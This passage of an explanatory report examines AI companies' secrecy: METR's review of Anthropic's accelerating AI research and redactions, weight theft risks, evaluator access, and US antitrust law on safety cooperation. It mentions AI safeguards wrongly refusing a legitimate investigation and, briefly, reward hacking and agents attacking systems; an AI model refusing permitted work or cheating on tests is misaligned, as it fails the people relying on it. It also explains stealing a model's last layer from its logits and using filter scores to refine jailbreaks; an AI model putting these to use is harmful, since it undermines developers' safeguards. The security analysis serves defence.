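The list covers several rows of the table of secrets above, but the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic refused to provide information in a few cases. METR worked only from records and interviews. It neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

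METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Most, but not all, of the team agreed.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared two growth rates:

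acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 ÷ points gained per year before

It estimated this ratio at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If Anthropic's scores had been rising by 10 points a year, they would now be rising by 19.

The interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it allows for error in each model's score but not for the choice of models to include. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Bot Mutiny reports that METR got only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

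According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its Claude Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* identifies three of them by the code names Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October. The unreleased models also made a lasting change in the trend look more likely than a single jump, which an outsider who followed only product launches could not have judged.

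METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that the use of AI accounted for about 80% of the increase in the pace of progress, and hiring and other causes for the rest. Those other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI contributed.

Staff estimated a much larger effect on their own work. In informal Slack polls, they said the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. A researcher who can write the code for an experiment in an hour instead of a day still has to wait for it to run, and the experiment may fail. In interviews, one researcher said AI help had let people try many ideas they would once have skipped, while another thought hiring was probably the largest factor.

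### What readers can no longer check

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the published version, and METR had the right to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. They depended on it, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still freely state its main conclusions about risk.

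According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. Readers can't weigh those interpretations or compare the evidence with what they know from elsewhere, so they have to rely on METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal for such an important question. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

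Anthropic redacted the analysis of whether a shortage of data, computing power or new algorithms would prevent further progress in the following 12 months, Mowshowitz notes. METR saw no sign that it would, but said that its view had changed several times as it received more detail and that it was not confident in its final assessment. Without the analysis, outside experts can't check whether METR missed a bottleneck. Anthropic's redactions also limited how precisely METR could describe its estimates of the acceleration, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

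Mowshowitz infers that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public figures. That is possible, since METR says it relied most on that evidence. But METR also says much of it was ambiguous, so it may not all have pointed towards faster progress.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its safety policy, responded on the day of publication. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made its work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them might give other developers a roadmap for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision but said it was still weighing the pros and cons.

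McCandlish's second reason would matter even to someone who did not care about Anthropic's profits. If a particular way of using agents had doubled the pace of research, publishing a description of it could soon double the pace elsewhere. This argument also suits Anthropic commercially, since it recommends the same secrecy, but that does not make it wrong. The faster AI research accelerates, the more the public needs the evidence, but by this argument the case for hiding it also grows stronger.

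The argument that disclosure would give rivals a roadmap is much stronger for the causes of progress than for its amount. A rival who learns that Anthropic's progress has doubled knows that an effective method exists, but still has to find it. Anthropic accepted this when it let METR publish the ratio.

McCandlish also said that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it promises as its models become more capable. To let readers test METR's judgement, Anthropic would have to release some of the evidence on causes and bottlenecks, perhaps in a less detailed form, rather than just another overall figure.

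### An understatement in the August risk report

METR also compared the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic issued in August. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

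According to Brinsa's account, the public version said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version put the central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

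The public wording accurately stated Anthropic's best estimate but was misleading about how close that estimate was to two, which mattered because of Anthropic's own rules. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the Responsible Scaling Policy's threshold is met when overall progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In the filing for its share sale, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the project and did not see the unredacted report, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

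METR's estimate is not enough to answer that question. It compares current progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been unusually slow for Anthropic, whereas the policy uses the fastest sustained earlier rate. A faster baseline would give a lower ratio. The policy also refers to overall progress, while the index mostly measures progress on tasks that are easy to grade.

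### Safety research that stays inside

Companies may also hold back the methods they use to make models safe. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing current and former researchers, reported that Google DeepMind had made publishing harder and introduced a six-month delay for generative-AI papers it considered strategic. One researcher said DeepMind had blocked a paper about vulnerabilities in ChatGPT because publishing it might look like an attack on OpenAI. A person close to the company denied that it blocked such papers and said it gave other developers time to fix a flaw before publishing.

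A company has a commercial motive to keep a safety method secret if the method also improves the product. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns from people's choices between its answers, grew partly out of research on making AI follow human intentions. When OpenAI applied it to GPT-3 in 2022, people preferred answers from a model with 1.3 billion weights trained this way to answers from the original model with 175 billion. OpenAI published that result, but a company that found something as valuable today would have billions of dollars of revenue to protect. Companies have the same motive to keep secret a better way of preventing reward hacking, because a model that repairs programs instead of cheating on the tests is easier to sell.

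But a company may leave a method unpublished for reasons other than keeping it from rivals. Researchers may have moved on to the next model before writing up their last experiment. A result may be negative, depend on software that nobody outside the company has, or apply to only one model. Publishing the exact rules of a filter would help people get around it. Companies have also published important safety work that their rivals could use, including OpenAI's Safe Completions method and the auditing game in which Anthropic's teams searched for a model's hidden objective.

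Outsiders can't tell what share of their safety research companies publish, because they don't know how much the companies complete. A laboratory that publishes 20 safety papers in a year might have completed 25 projects or 100. It could make its claims about how much it publishes testable by listing the main safety methods behind each released model and marking each one as published, awaiting publication or withheld. An evaluator with access to training records could check that list without publishing any of the methods.

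### Telling a secret from an embarrassment

A company can hide an unflattering fact by calling it commercially sensitive, and outsiders who can't see the fact can't easily object. One test is whether a rival could use the missing detail. A rival that learned which changes had made Anthropic's training more efficient could copy them, but learning that an internal estimate was 1.97 instead of "less than two" would help it very little. The vagueness of the August report is therefore hard to explain as protection of know-how, though caution about an uncertain number would explain it without any intention to mislead.

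Anthropic could have redacted the private figures from METR's review, but to its credit it later let METR publish them. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, also gives the company credit for voluntarily disclosing alarming things in the August report, provided that it did not leave out the worst. Publishing some bad news shows that a company does not hide everything unflattering, but readers still can't tell how it chose what to include.

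Another sign that a secret is genuinely commercial is that the company will disclose something in its place. It could give a growth rate instead of exact computing figures, describe a training environment without naming its supplier, or promise to release a number after a year, when rivals will have less use for it. If it refuses all of these, it may be protecting its reputation. But some commercial secrets, such as the discovery that a particular method works at all, lose their value if disclosed in any form.

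The best evidence of what companies withhold comes from reviewers who have read both the redacted and unredacted versions of a report. In March 2026, METR reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and its review covered the redactions as well as the argument (METR, 2026). Reviewers with this access can say whether a redacted passage contains a technique or a failure, and whether it would change the conclusion, without repeating the passage.

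Even this works only for information the reviewer knows is missing. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any particular redactions in its February 2026 risk report, yet METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. A reader who looked only for blacked-out passages would have missed this. METR could identify the gap because Anthropic had answered more than two dozen of its questions and shown it a draft of an internal review.

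McCandlish's reasons for redaction apply to readers who might build a competing model or pass the information to someone who would. They apply much less to a legislature that can keep the evidence confidential, so Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full report and whatever else Anthropic knows about the acceleration.

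## What security risks does sharing internals create?

Companies have security reasons for secrecy as well as commercial ones. A developer could lose some of its lead if a rival learned how it divides its training budget, but a criminal couldn't use that information. The exact score at which a filter blocks a request is of little use to a rival, but it could greatly help someone trying to get a model's help making a weapon. Weights are sensitive for both reasons. Some know-how is too, because a better training method would also speed up less careful developers.

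The severity of each risk depends on how the company gives access. For example, an evaluator who runs tests on the company's own servers has no copy of the weights that could be leaked or stolen.

### Stolen weights

Model weights are an attractive target for theft because running a model costs far less than training one, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, a nonprofit US research organization. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, but by RAND's estimate of running costs, a thief could generate a million tokens for under $5. The thief would also need to know the architecture, but might be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

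A company that hosts a model runs the filters and logs as separate programs on its own machines, and its staff can close the accounts of people who misuse the model. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had misused Claude, including in ways that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Anthropic could do this partly because it oversees the system Claude runs on.

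A thief who copies the weights gets none of these programs. The copied model would still be trained to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who holds the weights can train that away. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards on open-weight models are "effectively meaningless" for this reason, and the same is true of safeguards on stolen models.

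A company can't get stolen weights back. Every copy works as well as the original, and a thief can post one for anyone to download. RAND counts at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, and cites models from Meta and the French company Mistral. If a company later finds a dangerous flaw, it can repair the model it hosts but not the copies.

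The harm from a theft depends on what the model can do. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter in July 2026 defending open-weight models, partly because defenders need capable models too. Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents after the safeguards on Claude models misclassified the investigation as an attempted attack. Theft is most dangerous when a model is safe to offer only with safeguards.

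### How well companies protect their weights

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to armed break-ins. It defined five security levels (SLs) based on which attackers each should stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, regular software updates |
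| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, external security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Interfaces that make weights hard to copy, attacks by an expert external test team |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
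| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network for weights not in production use, eight independent layers of security |

SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a company at that level. In 2024 RAND judged that no company could yet reach SL5, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

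Model weights are large files, so defenders can slow their theft by limiting how fast a server sends out data. At one megabyte per second, a one-terabyte file takes almost 12 days to send, compared with less than three hours at 100 megabytes per second. But such a limit also restricts legitimate use. An answer of 1,000 tokens is about four kilobytes of text, so a server limited to one megabyte per second could send only about 250 such answers each second. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about whether such limits were worth their drawbacks.

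METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists weight security among the elements common to 12 companies' policies. Google DeepMind's policy has recommended protection ranging from about SL2 to about SL4, depending on a model's abilities. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Anthropic has described itself as "highly protected" against most attempts to steal its weights, including by organized cybercriminals and corporate spies. SL3 should stop both groups. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an outside commentary, also puts the leading companies at roughly SL3, which would leave them exposed to well-resourced states.

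OpenAI says it invests heavily in security and keeps its weights out of the shared repository that holds much of its code. But five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that some employees had warned for years about lax controls, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*. In July 2026, three researchers from the cybersecurity firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and reached the shared repository from there. In October, the startup Cathedral Systems said it had hacked into Anthropic and read Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data included some business contacts and basic user records.

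NDTV does not report that anyone took weights in either case, but both break-ins suggest that outsiders can already reach some internal information without an evaluator's help.

### Reconstructing part of a model from its scores

Someone who never touches the weights may still be able to work out a few of them from the values a model returns. A model's last layer turns a list of h internal numbers into a logit for each of the l tokens in its vocabulary. The number h is the model's width, which companies often keep secret because it gives a clue to the model's total size. The last layer multiplies the list, g, by a table of weights, W, with l rows and h columns:

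z = Wg

The result, z, is the list of logits. Suppose the width is 2 and the vocabulary has five tokens. Every list of five logits is then a weighted sum of the same two lists, the columns of W, so the logits contain at most two independent patterns, whatever the prompt. In a real model the vocabulary is also much larger than the width, so counting the independent patterns in its logits reveals the width.

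Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed that this works on commercial models. With OpenAI's permission, they found that two older models, ada and babbage, had widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also recovered these models' last layers, for about $4 and $12. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, they found only the widths, for about $200 and $800. They estimated that extracting the last layers would cost about $2,000 and $8,000, but did not try. OpenAI confirmed that the widths were correct and asked them not to publish the GPT-3.5 Turbo widths.

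The researchers recovered only a small part of each model, its last layer. In LLaMA 7B, the open-weight model they used to check the method, that layer has 32,000 × 4,096 weights, or about 131 million out of seven billion. They recovered the layer only in a scrambled form, multiplied by an unknown table of numbers. They saw no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers and no immediate practical use for the last one.

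Google and OpenAI changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Some possible defences can harm honest users too. For example, adding noise to the scores would hinder an attacker but could make the scores less useful to an evaluator.

Interfaces can still expose more than a company intends. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the security firm Xint found a flaw in OpenAI's compaction process, which condenses long conversations. The flaw let researchers move reasoning traces between models, which could have made distillation cheaper.

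### Personal data in the training set

Training data can include people's names, addresses and private messages. A company may choose to share its own trade secrets, but it can't waive other people's privacy. Goyal and colleagues point out that even API access can be enough to extract training data.

Output probabilities add to this risk because a model usually gives a very high probability to text it has memorised. For a ten-digit phone number with one token per digit, a model that hasn't memorised the number gives each correct digit a probability of about 0.1, so the total loss is about 23. If it has memorised the number and gives each digit 0.95, the loss is about 0.5. Someone who suspects that a number belongs to a certain person could use this difference to check, even if the developer has trained the model not to output phone numbers.

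An evaluator who can read the training set directly doesn't need such tricks, but few safety questions require reading personal records. Charnock and colleagues describe several degrees of disclosure. A company can list the topics and sources it excluded, and can also estimate how much dangerous material got past its filters. At the most open level, evaluators can run controlled searches of the data. To check whether a developer had removed instructions for making weapons, an evaluator could search for them on the company's machines and take away only the number of matches. Some privacy risk would remain, since a search narrow enough to match one person can reveal something about that person.

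### Details that help an attacker

Suppose a filter gives each request a danger score from 0 to 1 and blocks anything above 0.8. An attacker who sees only that the filter blocked two versions of a request can't tell which came closer to passing. If the attacker can see that rewording the request lowered its score from 0.95 to 0.85, they can build on that rewording in the next attempt. Charnock and colleagues give other examples of details that are risky to share, such as the filter's weights and the collections of attack prompts that companies use in safety training.

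This is a good reason not to publish such details while attackers can still use them, but the details lose much of their value once the company fixes the weakness. A company can therefore show a flaw to a few testers first and describe it publicly after fixing it, but it can't make stolen weights safe in this way.

OpenAI and Anthropic have already shared this kind of information with UK AISI and CAISI. According to Charnock and colleagues, the companies provided several versions of their filters, along with design details, known vulnerabilities and the filters' scores, so that the two institutes could find weaknesses more accurately.

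### Which kinds of access are riskiest

Charnock and colleagues rank black-box access as the safest for the company, grey-box as riskier and white-box as the riskiest. The table adds the extreme case of giving an evaluator a copy of the weights.

| Access | Main security risk | How a company can reduce it | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Misuse of a version with few restrictions | Named accounts and logs | A dishonest evaluator can keep the answers |
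| Grey-box | Clues to the architecture, and tested ways around safeguards | Limits on which values leave the server | Evaluators remember what they learned |
| White-box on the company's servers | More values from which to reconstruct the model | A controlled interface or work on site | The interface may have flaws |
| A copy of the weights | Theft of the whole model | Security at the evaluator as strong as the company's | Nobody can recall a stolen copy |

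The ranking mostly reflects how easily someone could copy the model or its design. It is less useful for judging the risk of misuse, because Charnock and colleagues class helpful-only models and the ability to switch off filters as black-box access. A helpful-only model would probably be more useful to someone planning a cyberattack than another model's gradients.

The evidence that white-box access is dangerous also comes partly from research on much simpler cases. Charnock and colleagues warn that this access could let evaluators recover internal parameters or even weights, and they cite two earlier studies. According to Carlini and colleagues, one study used gradients to copy a two-layer network, and the other extracted a private final layer from a model whose other layers were public. Carlini and colleagues say that earlier methods for copying whole networks do not scale to commercial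 language models.

RAND points out that most uses of a model don't require unrestricted read access to its full weights. Its Security Level 3 (SL3) already requires a company's own staff to work through interfaces that make the weights hard to copy. An evaluator could do white-box work through the same interfaces or at the company's offices.

Even then, deeper access requires sending more data off the server. For a model with a width of 4,096 and two bytes per number, the activations from one layer over 1,000 tokens are about eight megabytes, roughly 2,000 times the size of the text. That much traffic would make it harder to notice someone smuggling out weights. The company can avoid most of this traffic by running the evaluator's probe on its own server and releasing only the results.

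Charnock and colleagues conclude that companies could already offer output probabilities, fine-tuning and filter responses without significant security risk. They base this on safeguards that work in other industries, not on a record of evaluators using such access safely. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

### Evaluators as new insiders

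People can remember what they see even if the weights stay on the company's servers. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that some technical know-how can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. An evaluator with employee-level access could leak it in the same ways. Anthropic and OpenAI pledged that level of access in September, although Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI's November agreements fall short of it.

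Each added evaluator increases the risk more when fewer people already have the same access. Suppose each person with access has a 0.1% chance of causing a leak in a year, independently of the others. If 1,000 employees can already see a document, adding six evaluators raises the chance of at least one leak from 63.2% to 63.5%. If only 30 people can reach the weights, adding six raises it from 3.0% to 3.5%, a much larger proportional increase. Some of RAND's experts thought companies should limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

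The recent insider cases NDTV describes involve employees. In January 2026, a US jury convicted a former Google employee accused of stealing thousands of pages of confidential AI information for China. In October, US agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. These cases are weak evidence of how trustworthy evaluators are, since companies have had far more employees than evaluators.

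Evaluators also create some risks that employees don't. An organization that reviews several companies may hold secrets from all of them, which makes it a tempting target. RAND's list of ways to steal weights includes attacks through vendors that have access to a company's information, and its SL3 requires suppliers' security to match the company's own. A small nonprofit may struggle to meet that standard, but it can reduce the risk by leaving its notes and data on the company's systems.

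The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that companies worry embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. Measures under discussion include having company staff watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. Both would make leaks less likely but evaluation harder. Staff might speak less openly to an evaluator while a colleague is watching, and the few qualified evaluators could each work inside only one company at a time.

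### The security that outsiders add

RAND's advice for protecting secrets includes sharing some of them with outsiders. At SL3, a company should pay an elite external team to attack its systems and give that team access to the systems' design and code. The company's staff may share mistaken assumptions about its defences, and an outsider who knows the design can test those assumptions without first spending months working out how the systems work.

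CAISI, for example, learned how ChatGPT Agent's parts fitted together before it found the two vulnerabilities. Carlini and colleagues worked with the affected companies to add defences before publishing. A separate group discovered the same weakness at about the same time, so a malicious attacker might well have found it too.

Outside reviewers might also have helped with the kind of weakness that preceded the Hugging Face breach. Three people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the company had not regularly reviewed the security of internal tools such as sandboxes, and that employees often modified them without testing the changes for security problems. OpenAI says it now reviews the tools regularly. An evaluator could check that claim by examining the tools' code and the review records, without handling the weights.

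## What does the law forbid, allow and require?

In the United States, whether a company can legally share its model internals depends mainly on who would receive them. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, so it can limit what OpenAI tells Anthropic but has little effect on what either company shows METR. Other laws require AI developers to disclose safety information, mostly to regulators and the public.

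### What Section 1 forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on agreements between companies, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts read the law as banning only unreasonable restraints. They use two standards to decide whether a restraint is unreasonable.

Some agreements are illegal per se, meaning a court condemns them without examining their effects or the reasons for them. Courts judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. Agreements to fix prices, divide up a market or restrict output normally fall under the per se rule, as the legal researcher Nicholas Felstead explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). If two AI companies agreed on a minimum price for their models, spending the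 extra money on safety would not be a defense in court.

Section 1 applies only if there is an agreement. A company that decides on its own to delay a model does not violate Section 1, even if a rival then does the same.

The Department of Justice (DOJ) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce antitrust law, but state attorneys general and private parties can also sue. Private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses. A company therefore can't rely entirely on reassurance from federal officials.

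### Test results and product plans

Felstead thinks joint testing and exchanging incident reports are unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns, and that most such projects would probably survive a challenge under the rule of reason. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, each company could still decide for itself what to fix and when to release its next model.

Exchanging product plans is riskier because it can weaken competition even if nobody promises anything. Suppose Company A plans to release a model in March and learns that Company B's competing model won't be ready until September. A can raise its prices or delay its release, knowing its customers will have no better alternative for six months. Learning that B's current model is vulnerable to a particular jailbreak wouldn't give A that opportunity.

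Model internals often contain both kinds of information. Test results from an unreleased model may reveal a dangerous ability, but they also show how far its developer has progressed. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that fear of regulators may be why the 2025 exercise covered only released models. It offers no direct evidence for this, and commercial secrecy would explain the restriction equally well.

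Companies can often share safety information without revealing commercially sensitive information. A developer could warn others about a faulty training environment without giving the model's overall scores, training budget or release date. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a legal commentary, advises companies to define a joint project narrowly, limit sensitive exchanges and keep making business decisions independently.

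Passing information through a third party does not always avoid antitrust risk. In July 2026, a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit claiming that Atlantic City casino hotels had fixed room rates through shared pricing software. According to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), the court found an unlawful agreement plausible partly because the hotels allegedly knew that their competitors were also giving the software private data. Another appeals court had upheld the dismissal of a similar case about Las Vegas hotels. An evaluator that reports on each company's safety separately does something very different from this software, but it would come closer if it told each company how quickly the others' unreleased models were improving.

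Antitrust officials pay attention to such exchanges. In April 2026, the acting head of the DOJ's antitrust division was asked about reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together to stop others from copying their models. He declined to discuss the case but said the division monitored this kind of activity, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

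### Agreements to delay a model

Companies take the greatest legal risk if they agree to slow down. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) examines a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. Developers would test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop working on it and notify the others, who would stop work on similar models. Everyone would resume once they had met agreed safety thresholds. The legal risk depends on what commits the companies to pause.

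| Version | How it works | Felstead's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each developer decides alone, under public pressure | Little risk, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | Developers promise each other to pause when a model fails | High risk that a court treats it as an output restriction, illegal per se |
| Shared auditor | Each developer signs its own contract with the same auditor, which tells them when to pause | Easier to defend, but one company's failure still stops another's work |
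| Legal requirement | A law orders developers to pause | Obeying it does not violate antitrust law |

A pause is more likely to hold if the companies commit to it in writing, check on each other and punish anyone who breaks it. But these steps also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement.

A court might not accept safety as a defence in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous construction. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because it contradicted the Sherman Act's basic premise that competition produces better results.

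AI companies could point to a later case about college football, *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984). The Court said that the rule of reason applies to some restrictions in industries where competitors must cooperate for the product to exist. This comparison looks weak for a pause, because AI companies already sell models without coordinating their releases, unlike football teams, which can't play a match without agreed rules. Felstead sees a better argument, which is that a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had never bought the product, so a court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause that only a failed safety test could trigger.

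The companies are already facing a lawsuit of this kind. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported it the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to their chatbots sued the companies, claiming that they had made an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of the subscriptions. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own.

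They would still have to prove an agreement. Chief executives can praise the same essay without agreeing to anything with each other, and courts have held that companies can respond to each other's behaviour without conspiring. But even a weak case can take years and cost a lot to defend.

### The missing federal guidelines

For more than 20 years, companies could consult federal guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which the DOJ and FTC issued in 2000. The guidelines included "safety zones" for projects the agencies would presume to be lawful. One zone covered companies with a combined market share of 20% or less. Another covered joint research if at least three other independent efforts could serve as close substitutes.

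The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, saying the guidelines relied on outdated policies and no longer reflected the law. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chairman, voted against the withdrawal. The agencies began a public inquiry into a replacement in February 2026 and stopped taking comments in May, according to the newsletter essay *The "Safety" Cartel*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported that the agencies were still working on the replacement in July. In November, antitrust experts were still asking for guidance on AI safety.

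Bringing back the old safety zones would probably not help the leading AI companies. Together they likely have well over 20% of the market, and if most of them joined a research project, fewer than three comparable efforts might remain outside it. New guidelines would have to address safety work directly.

Cybersecurity offers a precedent. In 2014, the DOJ and FTC said that companies could share technical information about cyber threats with little antitrust risk if they did it properly. Stanley Woodward, the DOJ official in charge of antitrust, said in September 2026 that the administration was considering updating that guidance to cover AI, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. A warning about a new jailbreak closely resembles a warning about a new computer virus. The 2014 guidance gives much less support for discussing training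 budgets or release dates, because it covered technical threats, not business strategy.

### Felstead's proposals

Felstead argues that uncertainty discourages companies from cooperating even when a court would probably side with them. He suggests several changes, each to protect something different.

Congress could extend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, a 1993 law that encourages joint research. It requires courts to judge research ventures formed by contract under the rule of reason, and it lets companies that notify the government limit any damages to the plaintiff's actual losses instead of three times that amount. Felstead thinks the law already covers much joint safety testing. It does not cover agreements to restrict output, so he proposes an exception for temporary pauses that respond to a specific danger and are open to review.

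Congress could also create an exemption for exchanging information about the risks of frontier models, based on a 2015 law for cyber threats. This would do the most for companies that want to share internals with each other. A draft by the Law Reform Institute would protect any exchange of information or assistance that relates to such a risk and is meant to prevent, investigate or reduce it. That wording is broad, since almost any detail of training could relate to a risk, but the draft would let the DOJ and FTC ask a court to stop exchanges that harmed competition.

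Even without new legislation, the agencies could issue guidelines, or companies could ask the DOJ for a business review letter saying how it would respond to a specific plan. OpenAI and Anthropic could have submitted their draft testing agreement for this review. A favourable letter would not stop states or customers from suing, although Mondaq notes that courts may find federal guidance persuasive.

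### Do the companies need an exemption?

Amodei's September essay asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain conversations about safety. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before acting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. OpenAI's Chris Lehane also saw no need for a waiver to cover the company's safety talks with Anthropic and Google, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

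The two companies disagree less than it seems, because they were partly talking about different things. OpenAI is probably right that rivals can discuss jailbreaks and safety tests under existing law. Amodei also wanted the companies to agree on development limits. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, he suggested they could limit, among other things, the computing power used in training and the use of AI to improve AI. Those limits look much more like an output restriction than discussions of jailbreaks and safety tests do.

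Current and former officials have mostly opposed an exemption. Jonathan Kanter, who led the DOJ's antitrust division under President Biden, said the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety, according to Mondaq. Woodward offered to meet any leading AI company with concerns but said in mid-September that none had asked. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by 7 October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

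Antitrust specialists are also sceptical. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of a panel of experts opposed an exemption but thought guidance would help. The Chamber is a business lobby and did not name the respondents or say how many there were, so this is only a rough indication of opinion. One respondent warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that harm competition.

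Kanter's assurance does not fully answer Felstead's concern. Felstead accepts that most safety work is probably legal, but says a company's lawyers may advise against it anyway, and the subscribers' lawsuit gives them a new reason to do so. But that lawsuit is about slowing down, so it is a poor reason to refuse to share a description of a dangerous fault.

### Could safety cooperation protect the leading companies?

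Aidan Gomez, whose company Cohere competes with the largest developers, also opposes an antitrust waiver because he thinks it would help them write the rules for everyone else. Ferguson similarly said that companies asking for both new regulations and an exemption were asking for barriers against new competitors. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), two critics call the request for an exemption "a ruse".

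The objection holds even if the companies are sincere. If a safety standard required $20 million of testing for each new model, the tests would cost 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but 20% for one that earns $100 million. Even if the tests are worthwhile, they favour the larger company. *The "Safety" Cartel* adds that a company that helps to set a safety threshold also influences when its competitors can release their models.

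Exchanging information about faults is a smaller problem, because it does not stop anyone from releasing a model. It can still disadvantage outsiders if the largest companies warn only each other. The companies could largely remove that disadvantage by giving smaller developers the same warnings, which would also make more models safer. A public body would have a better claim than the leading companies to set rules on who may release a model.

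### What companies must disclose

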